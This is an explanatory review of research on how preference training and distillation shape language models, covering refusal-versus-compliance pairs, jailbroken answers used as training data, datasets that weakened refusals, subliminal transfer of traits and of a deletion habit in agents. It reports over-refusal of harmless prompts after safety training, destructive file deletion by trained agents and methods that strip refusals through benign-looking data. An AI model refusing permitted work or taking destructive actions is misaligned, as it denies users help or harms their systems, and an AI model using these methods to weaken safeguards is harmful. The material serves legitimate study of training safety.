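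Geng and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. If one weak teacher is right more often than another, the difference between them points partly toward the right answers, even if each teacher alone would pull the student in the wrong direction. The teachers' remaining errors are unlikely to align with the student's own.

Larger quality differences helped the student more, but the gains leveled off once the average difference reached about 0.55 points on a 1-to-5 scale scored by GPT-4o. Training on pairs of answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made the student worse. Both answers became less likely during this training, and the researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

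*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the rejected answer matters less. Geng and colleagues did find smaller gains when the chosen answers were much worse than the student's own, but chosen answers better than the student's added little.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got worse results from such pairs. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, its average score rose by 4.80 points. With answers from one larger and one smaller model instead, the score fell by 0.14 points, averaged over several such pairs. Their student models and tests differed from those of Geng and colleagues, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Curci and colleagues also found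 a specific fault in data from one fixed pair of models.

### When a pair teaches the wrong difference

Every model has habits of style, and if the same model always writes the chosen answers, its habits predict which answer is chosen. Curci and colleagues express this as the accuracy of guessing the chosen answer from one feature, such as the use of bullet points:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

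Here *p_c* and *p_r* are how often the chosen and rejected models' answers have the feature. If the chosen model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the rejected model 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. A student can then lower its loss by learning to use bullet points.

In pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the data from many models. Some OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length and still worked poorly, so length was not the whole problem. A simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, separated chosen from rejected answers to math problems very well in one set of pairs and perfectly in another. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of four students, but the gains were well below those from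 the judged data.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that more pairs of the same kind would not help, because the irrelevant difference is a property of the source and persists even with unlimited data. They propose adding *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the "chosen" label assigned at random.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, tried to train a model to recall facts from documents it had studied. They paired a reference answer with the model's own answer, which they marked as rejected. The pairs were meant to differ in factual accuracy, but about two thirds of the model's answers were correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO made these correct answers less likely too, and accuracy did not improve.

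They solved this by swapping the labels on the style-only pairs and weighting them so that the pushes on style cancel. With two pairs that differ in fact and three that differ only in style, each swapped pair gets a weight of 2/3. The total push toward the reference style is then 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, while the two factual pairs still teach the correct facts. Training this way improved accuracy.

### When the student almost never shows the behavior

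A preference pair can isolate the right trait without teaching the model to show it. Suppose a model opens an answer with "According to" once in ten million times. If training gives those words a log-ratio of +4, they become 55 times more common, still only about once in 180,000 answers. If the rejected opening's log-ratio has meanwhile fallen to −16, the loss is down to 0.127 and the weight on further updates is 0.12. DPO has then removed most of the loss, but a user would notice no change.

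Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, would still push strongly to make the same two words more likely, because its penalty for them would fall only from 16.1 to 12.1. Rafailov and colleagues therefore start DPO, where possible, from a model already fine-tuned on answers like those in the pairs. DPO is better suited to making a student favor something it sometimes does than to teaching it something new.

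The film model's pairs could meet this condition and still teach the wrong difference. Suppose 95% of its jailbroken opinions are longer than 100 words, but only 5% of its refusals are. By Curci and colleagues' formula, length alone would identify the opinion 95% of the time. Tone would also change from apologetic to confident, and quality might fall if the jailbreak produced careless criticism. A student could lower its loss by learning to judge films, but also by learning to write longer or more confident answers, and the pairs alone would not determine how much of each it learned.

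## What have pairs of refusals and compliant answers done to models?

No published experiment appears to have paired a proprietary model's default answers with its jailbroken ones and then measured what another model learned from them. *Imprinting* (2026) comes closest. It built teacher models with a disposition to accept harm and found that student models could acquire it from training data containing no harmful requests or refusals. But it used only public models, and its training data lacked the contrast between default and jailbroken answers.

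Researchers have, however, trained open models on many other pairs of refusals and compliant answers. Some did so to make a model safer, while others found that a standard dataset had made a model less safe. These experiments show how training on the contrast between refusing and complying changes a model, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

### Jailbroken answers as bad examples

Preference training for safety needs harmful answers to mark as rejected, but a model that refuses reliably rarely produces any. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) obtained such answers by jailbreaking models. For each of 2,000 harmful prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, they marked the model's ordinary refusal as chosen and its jailbroken answer as rejected. They then used an automatic classifier to discard any pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe or the rejected one was safe.

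The students were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Alpaca, an early chat model, and both seem to have learned from their own answers. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 because those models already refused too well to show much benefit. They trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token, so the length difference between a short refusal and a long harmful answer matters less.

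They also made rejected answers with other jailbreaks. The table shows how often the students gave harmful answers, averaged over four tests.

| Rejected answers used in training | Alpaca | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Theatrical and heavily stylized | 31.3% | 18.7% |
| Often cut off or ungrammatical | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Fluent and consistently harmful | 7.6% | 16.9% |

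The fluent answers produced by the researchers' own method worked best for both Mistral and Alpaca. Every set of pairs marked the refusal as the better answer, but training on one set made Mistral less safe. Mistral may have learned from that set to avoid broken sentences rather than harmful advice, although the method that produced it worked well for Alpaca.

Training on the fluent answers changed the students' scores on three multiple-choice tests of general ability by at most 0.2 points. Such tests can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

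Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, did check for this. They gave an extra round of DPO to four finished chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The rejected answers were each model's own unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts. The chosen answers came from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small, which the researchers told to respond as safely as possible. Each of the four chat models was trained on between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

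The researchers tested the models on subjects and jailbreak styles absent from training. The share of successful attacks fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs. According to the figures released with the models, the share fell from 34.7% to 3.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 27.4% to 0.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Scores on multiple-choice tests held steady here too, but after training on nearly 4,000 pairs, the larger Llama refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Its answers to open-ended questions also overlapped much less with the reference answers. The smaller Llama developed the same problem with harmless prompts once the researchers increased its training data to 50,000 examples, refusing up to 35% of one set and up to 70% of a harder set. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen did not develop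 this problem, even with 100,000 examples.

This side effect makes sense because a model can get every such pair right by always preferring the refusal, without judging whether the request is dangerous. Adding ordinary preference pairs made the models less safe in every combination the researchers tried, though one might have expected it to help.

### A regression nobody intended

Preference training had the opposite effect on the OLMo models from Ai2, making them more willing to answer harmful requests. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, publishes these models along with their training data and intermediate versions. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, used these to find out why the models had become more compliant.

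In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared OLMo 2 7B just before and after DPO. The later version answered some harmful requests that the earlier version refused, but it still refused the same requests when they were worded plainly. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Ai2 collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. For each of 378,000 pairs, the chosen answer was the one that scored best for its prompt, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. A refusal does not do what the user asked, so a grader scoring helpfulness could easily rank it below a compliant answer, even though Ai2 had not set out to reward harmful answers.

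To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri first gathered 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the earlier version of the model and averaged its internal states over each answer. They then subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The mean of these 150 differences, *b*, represents the change in behavior. They computed a similar difference, *d*, for every training pair by subtracting the rejected answer's average from the chosen answer's, and scored the pair by how closely the two directions matched:

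$$\text{score} = \frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean that a pair points in exactly the direction the model changed, and −1 that it points the opposite way. In the five pairs with the highest scores, all near 0.6, the chosen answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. In the five with the lowest scores, near −0.6, the chosen answer refused and the rejected answer complied. In one of these, the request was for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

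To test whether high-scoring pairs caused the change, the researchers edited the dataset and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point. The table shows the rate of harmful answers on 120 test prompts, relative to the rate after training on the original data.

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 37% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 22% |
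| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 16% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, only 8% of the dataset, eliminated most of the harmful answers and did not noticeably change scores in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both edits slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

Removing four source models was less selective, and would have discarded more than a third of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. The 16% is also the best result from several ways of choosing the four models.

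### The same problem in a newer dataset

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a second Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such problems before training. They examined Dolci, the preference dataset that Ai2 built for Olmo 3. It contains about 260,000 pairs, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's plainer account of the work.

The researchers used a tool that breaks down a model's internal states into recognizable concepts, such as religious language or a refusal, and measured which concepts appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. These differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed in the model's own answers after DPO. They also showed that some pairs in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests.

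DPO lowered refusals of harmful requests in all four models tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The largest was trained on Tülu 3's preference data, unlike the other three. DPO also lowered refusals of harmless requests, so the models had become less likely to refuse in general, rather than only misclassifying some dangerous requests as safe.

Models have also learned much narrower behaviors from these pairs. One cluster of prompts asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The chosen answers were stories and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Preference pairs can apparently release a very specific behavior as well as a general one, provided enough of them share it.

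Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies, including removing the responsible pairs, which could at best prevent the models from learning the unwanted behavior. Adjusting the training reward for each answer according to the concepts it contained worked more consistently across the four models, and a larger adjustment could increase refusals beyond what training on the data alone would have produced.

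Ai2 (2026) says Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to these pairs, so other data may also have contributed. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, because it is building the technique into a product. But the result is consistent with *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which reports that values relevant to safety became stronger in Olmo 3 7B during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

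Yoon, Jeung and colleagues report in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that training a model on a few harmless pairs favoring help over refusal can weaken its refusals broadly. A model may therefore not need to see any harmful request to learn to refuse less.

### The label decides the direction

The datasets that made models safer and those that made them less safe both paired refusals with compliant answers. They differed in which answer the trainer, or GPT-4o, had marked as chosen. At the start of DPO, swapping the labels on a pair exactly reverses its gradient.

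Xiao and Aranguri's experiment is the best evidence for this, because the 30,000 pairs stayed the same while their labels changed. Without the pairs, the model gave harmful answers at 37% of the original rate. Including them with their original labels raised that figure to 100%, and including them with swapped labels lowered it to 22%. The second effect may be smaller because the model had less room to improve once most of its harmful answers were gone.

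A smaller experiment changed labels less drastically. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model record details of each prompt and answer, such as the topic and whether the answer was a refusal. Fixed rules then turned these details into labels, ranking a refusal below an answer when the question was harmless and above it when the question asked how to do something dangerous.

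The researchers labeled 465 pairs in two ways. In the first, the language model described each prompt once and applied that description to all the answers to that prompt. In the second, it described the prompt again with each answer, so its interpretation of the same prompt could vary. The researchers then trained a model five times on each set of labels. Models trained on the consistent descriptions refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, about 3 percentage points less than models trained on the other set. Both groups refused about 85% of toxic prompts, with no detectable difference between them.

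The effect is small, but the two sets of labels came from the same rules and presumably agreed on many pairs. The result also shows that labels can do more than push a model toward refusing or complying with every request. If the chosen answer is sometimes the refusal and sometimes the compliant one, training rewards the model for distinguishing the requests that call for each.

Labels determine which answer training favors, but not which of the differences between the two answers matters, as Mistral's decline after training on ungrammatical rejected answers shows.

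### What a refusal and a compliant answer differ in

Suppose a trainer collects 1,000 requests for opinions on films, each paired with the film model's polite refusal and the opinion it gave after a jailbreak. The trainer always marks the opinion as the chosen response. The rule "do not refuse" then predicts all 1,000 labels, so a student model can learn that rule without learning any of the opinions.

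The main lesson of a refusal-compliance contrast is this rule, and it comes from the trainer rather than the vendor, because the trainer decided which of the vendor's model's two answers to prefer. Almost any chat model could supply pairs that teach it, including another vendor's model or the student itself, if someone could get the student to give its opinion. Dolci supports this, since training on its pairs made models refuse less even though none of the pairs came from an attempt to copy one particular vendor's safeguards.

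The pairs do contain some information specific to the film model, such as which requests it refuses. But this information is of little use to a student learning to comply, because the opinion is always the preferred answer, whatever the request is about. It would be more useful in training toward refusal. If the trainer preferred refusals for films and opinions for television series, the student would need to learn the boundary between them, which is a rule specific to this vendor.

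Swapping which answer in each pair is preferred may change what the student can learn from the original model, as well as whether it moves toward refusal or compliance. Pairs that favor refusal, combined with examples of permitted requests, could teach it a vendor's particular policy. Pairs that always favor compliance mostly train it to ignore whatever policy it already has. If the student then starts giving film opinions, the training may have released a behavior that its own policy suppressed, rather than transferred one from the original model.

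### Does the compliant answer carry the teacher's knowledge?

One objection is that a student trained on thousands of the film model's opinions might become a better critic. The model's opinion of *Vertigo* might be five paragraphs long and full of perceptive remarks about editing and pacing. None of these remarks appears in the refusal, so they don't cancel out when DPO compares the two answers, and training can make every one of them more likely.

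The objection is right that a compliant answer can include facts, arguments and turns of phrase that the student has never seen. But preference training is a poor way for the student to learn them.

One reason is that a refusal is very easy to tell from an opinion. In DPO, a pair's influence shrinks once the model clearly favors the chosen answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the refusal's log-ratio to −50 while leaving the opinion's at 0. The margin is then 5, and the weight on further updates from that pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. The student has learned not to give that refusal, but it is no more likely than before to give the opinion of *Vertigo*, and the pair has little further effect on training.

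Supervised fine-tuning on the opinion would keep training the student to predict every word of it. Contrasting the opinion with a refusal therefore adds little to what the student can learn about films, and under DPO it may hinder that learning.

Real training need not follow this example exactly, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *More is Less*. They trained six open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using several sources of answers. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the student wrote the rejected ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. The loss fell slowly when the student wrote both answers and a separate reward model picked the better one.

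Comparing the two versions also tests whether training on a strong teacher's answers transfers the teacher's knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained the students on 10,000 general prompts and tested them on commonsense reasoning, academic subjects and resistance to common misconceptions. Although GPT-4o was a much stronger model, each student's average score after training on GPT-4o's answers was within about a point of its average after training on its own answers.

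The averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. After learning from GPT-4o, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 50% on misconceptions and 37% on academic subjects, compared with 39% and 43% after learning from itself. The higher score on misconceptions might reflect a more cautious manner, better knowledge or both. The training and the tests were also broad. In the 2023 experiments on imitating ChatGPT, supervised fine-tuning on narrowly targeted answers helped where general conversations did not, so thousands of opinions on films might still improve a student model's film criticism.

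With prompts about safety, student models gave harmful answers more often when they learned to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own than when they learned only from their own. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 56% of test prompts after the first kind of training and 16% after the second. All six students showed the same pattern, with rates of 30% to 66% in the first case and 1% to 29% in the second.

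Wang and colleagues suspect that the students learned to recognize superficial features of GPT-4o's writing instead of what made an answer safe. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from a student's almost perfectly. In related tests with answers that people had chosen, matching the two answers' lengths, cleaning up their formatting or matching their relevance did not solve the problem. Trainers may therefore find it hard to identify and remove the difference that students pick up.

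This seems to conflict with the safety retrofit, in which answers from Mistral and Phi worked well as the chosen side. The rejected answers may explain the difference. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used only rejected answers that a classifier had labeled unsafe, so every pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, as well as one model with another. Wang and colleagues automatically marked GPT-4o's answer as chosen and the student's as rejected, and their students had already received safety training. Many of those pairs probably contrasted two acceptable answers, so the students had little except style to learn from them.

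Pairs of default and jailbroken answers from one proprietary model would avoid part of this problem, because any habit that appears in both answers, such as frequent semicolons, would tend to cancel out. But a two-line refusal shows few habits. The way the film model builds an argument or makes a joke would appear only in its opinions, and a student could learn some of that style as it learns to give opinions. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the teacher's style than to its knowledge.

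It is also stronger when the default answer is not a plain refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers. A film model trained like GPT-5 might answer a question about *Vertigo* with the plot and critical reception, and leave out only its own verdict. Its jailbroken answer might include all of that plus the verdict. The shared material would largely cancel out, so the verdict would make up much more of the remaining difference.

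The rule "do not refuse" would no longer explain those labels, because neither answer is a refusal. The student would have to learn something closer to "give a verdict", or perhaps just "say more". Even if it learned to give verdicts, they might not be good ones.

A direct test would need only a harmless rule like the film vendor's. One copy of a student model could learn from the vendor's pairs, and a second from pairs the student wrote itself about the same films. If both copies became equally willing to judge films but only the first became a better critic, the improvement would have come from the vendor's answers. If neither became a better critic, the pairs would have taught them little more than not to refuse.

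## Can a trait travel through data that does not show it?

Some training data gives readers no clue about what it might teach, unlike a pair made of a refusal and a film review. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pick up another model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers that model had written. They called this *subliminal learning*.

If this worked with any teacher, a company that bought only plot summaries from the film model could end up with that model's unstated opinions in its own model. A jailbroken model could also pass on its willingness to answer, even if it wrote only recipes.

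### A fondness for cats in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and describes its design. The teacher is an ordinary model with an added instruction that it loves cats. It receives the start of a list, such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and continues it. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it questions such as what its favorite animal is.

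Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves.

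The effect depends heavily on using the same system prompt as in training. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, a short message that tells the model its name. Without that prompt, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Another student was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with the usual one.

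Nief and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on (a common shortcut called LoRA), so they call subliminal learning an artifact. That conclusion now looks too strong, because later experiments produced the effect with full training, though the student needed far more lists, up to a million.

The numbers contain information about the trait, even though no reader could find it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write a given set of lists. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 searches. The search also succeeded on some lists that had failed to give a student the trait, so ordinary training does not always pick up the information in the data.

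### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. A simplified version needs only a few lines. Suppose the student still has the starting weights, and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

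$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore moves it toward the teacher, unless the two models' outputs are identical on the training data. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about. If training the teacher to like cats changed a weight that also slightly affects which numbers it writes, a student that adjusts this weight to match the numbers will change its attitude to cats as well.

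The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. Most of the difference between their outputs then comes from the different starting points, and a given weight may have a different function in each model.

The guarantee also holds only near the shared starting point and covers only the first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, whereas real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens in later steps with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits with the first ten. The student had the same starting weights and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

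The student never trained on a digit, but it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. At each step, the researchers compared the change that matched the spare outputs with the change that would improve digit reading. The two changes were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means identical, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. This small shared part taught the student to read digits. When the researchers removed it from every step, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it matched the spare outputs as well as before.

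### Why outsiders lack the right starting model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a teacher model it loves cats shifts its internal states in a particular direction, and that training student models on number lists the teacher writes shifts their states in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

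The shift changes how the model talks about cats and, as a side effect, which numbers it favors. This side effect depends on the model's particular weights. Blank and colleagues found that such directions helped a model predict its own number lists, but OLMo's directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's, so the numbers a cat-loving Qwen favors are not linked to cats in OLMo.

The same account explains why small edits can destroy the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it.

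Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights that Claude and Gemini started from, so a company that distills either model usually trains a different one, such as Qwen or Llama. The theorem does not cover that case. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, as Cloud and colleagues did, starts from the same model as the teacher, but the resulting weights stay with OpenAI. The condition could also hold if a vendor had built its product on a public model. If the film model were a modified Qwen, for example, a rival could train its student from the same Qwen.

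### Teachers altered to refuse less

Konig and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the subject of suppressed behavior. They weakened refusals in two open chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by shifting the models' internal states against the refusal direction. They had the altered models answer harmless prompts, starting from a pool of 1,000, and fine-tuned unaltered copies of the same models on the answers. They then tested each fine-tuned copy on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses.

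Since harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, they also trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. Their *transfer ratio* counts only the difference between the two students:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of altered teacher} - \text{control student}}{\text{altered teacher} - \text{unaltered teacher}}$$

Each term is an unsafe response rate. A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table leaves out the mildest alteration, which barely affected the teachers.

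| Alteration | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama's students stayed safe until the teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while Qwen's became steadily less safe. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training was harder to undo. The control student hardly changed in either case, so altering the teacher accounts for almost all of the loss of safety.

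It is less clear that the increase was subliminal. The prompts were harmless, but the only filter the researchers describe removed broken or repetitive answers. The remaining answers may have been more eager or had fewer warnings because the teacher was altered, and a student could copy that in the ordinary way. The most strongly altered Llama also gave incoherent answers to 19% of the harmful test prompts, which makes its 0.32 less reliable than the 0.25 in the row above. The researchers did not test a teacher altered in a random direction, so text from any disturbed model might have had part of the same effect.

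The students had the same starting weights as their teachers, as the theorem requires, and Konig and colleagues limit their conclusions to distillation within one model family. The students also did not need to learn anything harmful from the data, because each was a copy of its teacher and already had whatever abilities the teacher's refusals had suppressed.

### Deleting files without seeing a deletion

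In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for a similar effect in agents, which act by calling software tools. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to solve problems by deleting things. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that didn't require deletion, such as producing a report. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

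The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete, archive or flag for review. In a second test, the student could look around before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. Two control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the deletion tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

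| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, simulated system | Simulated tasks ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, reversible-tool teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the effect in the first column is unrelated to deletion. All three teachers wrote terse plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this habit will sometimes go straight to a destructive one. When the students could investigate first, both controls acted much like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still took a destructive action first about 20 percentage points more often.

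The result varies a lot between runs. The 35.5% is an average of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. In a revision of the paper, Dang and colleagues report smaller effects than in their first test, which had only 20 tasks, and withdraw a claim about which settings weaken the transfer.

The keyword filter may even have helped to pass on the habit. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers'. The prompts that survived were therefore an unusual selection, which could carry information that no single plan contains. This can't fully explain the transfer, because it also occurred with larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter. The researchers could not identify what carried the habit.

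In one comparison across model families, Qwen2.5-7B learned from the Llama teacher. Its rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three runs, but in one run it fell to 3.6%, and there was no Qwen control student. An earlier, smaller experiment with a harmless preference for one file-permission command showed a larger increase, from 0% to 45%. These results are not strong enough to overturn the evidence that hidden signals depend on a shared starting model.

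### Associations that cross between model families

A proprietary model's answers can still change an unrelated student model in ways their content doesn't suggest. In 2026, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other teacher models, and removed every item that mentioned an AI model or company. They fine-tuned open models on the remaining answers and asked the fine-tuned models who they were.

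The base model OLMo-3-32B identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on human-written text and in 52.8% after training on text from Claude Sonnet 4. It identified itself as a GPT model 45.5% of the time after training on the human-written text and 70.5% after training on text from GPT-4o. OLMo-3-32B shares no starting weights with either teacher model.

This is probably because the student had already learned to connect the style with the name. Web text now includes many chatbot conversations, and OLMo-3's pre-training data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. A model trained on enough of Claude's writing alongside Claude's name can learn that whoever writes this way is called Claude. When fine-tuning makes the student write this way, it also starts calling itself Claude. The effect nearly disappeared in two of three students when the researchers had another model rewrite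 Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting.

The change also seems shallow. Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But when asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, while Claude called the island's status contested.

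A follow-up experiment complicates the explanation that style determines identity. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote answers while imitating one of the others, and three student models trained on the results. Under that explanation, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude should say that it is Claude. On average, claims to be the imitated model rose only 0.3 percentage points compared with training on the same writer's normal answers. Claims to be the actual writer stayed 17.7 points higher than after training on human answers.

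The students' writing moved 10.6 points toward the imitated model's on a classifier trained to distinguish the three teachers. But in 35 of 36 cases, the classifier still attributed more of their writing to the actual writer than to the imitated model. The imitations were partial, so enough of the writer's own style may have survived to suggest its name. Some other trace of the writer could also be responsible, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

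Either way, this differs from a fondness for cats hidden in numbers. A *hidden signal* depends on the quirks of one set of weights, so it should transfer only to student models that share those weights. An *association* depends on something a reader could notice, such as a tone or a formatting habit, which the student's pre-training has linked to something else. Since most models learn from similar web text, the same association can work in many of them. Rewording the data can remove either one, so transfer between unrelated models is better evidence of an association than a trait that disappears after rewording.

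Associations may explain some other cases. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that a liking for New York City, Catholicism or Stalin passed between model families through normal-looking text. Hu and colleagues note that such transfer becomes possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as everyday questions do, unlike number lists.

For the film vendor, this means a rival's Qwen could start using the film model's name after training on that model's plot summaries. Qwen could learn the film model's verdict on *Vertigo* from those summaries only if its pre-training text had already connected that verdict with the summaries' style.

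### Many weak hints in preference data

Preference pairs can also carry a trait that none of them shows. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities, which they call log-linearity:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \psi(p, r)\cdot\phi(s)$$

Here *s* is a standing instruction such as "respond in Spanish", *p* is a prompt and *r* is an answer. The formula represents the instruction as one list of numbers, φ(*s*), and the prompt and answer together as another, ψ(*p*, *r*). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives roughly the log-probability of the answer. Each list has about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

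Every pair of answers therefore leans slightly toward or away from every possible instruction, even an unrelated one. For example, an instruction to respond in Spanish makes two English answers to a question about taxes less likely, but probably not by exactly the same amount. If the chosen answer's likelihood falls less than the rejected one's, training on the pair moves the model slightly toward responding in Spanish.

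In an ordinary dataset these pushes mostly cancel. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected the pairs that leaned most toward a given instruction. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model 0.05 units toward Spanish and 1 unit in some random direction. After 10,000 pairs, the pushes toward Spanish total 500 units, while the random pushes partly cancel and total only about 100. A student trained on pairs selected this way answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also gave students a villainous persona or a preference for an animal, and it worked when the student came from a different model family than the model that selected the pairs.

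The theory's explanation for this is that, if different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways, a pair that leans toward Spanish for one model should do so for another. Like an association, this effect depends on what the models have in common, but no reader could notice it in the text. Hidden signals and associations are therefore less distinct than the experiments with numbers suggest.

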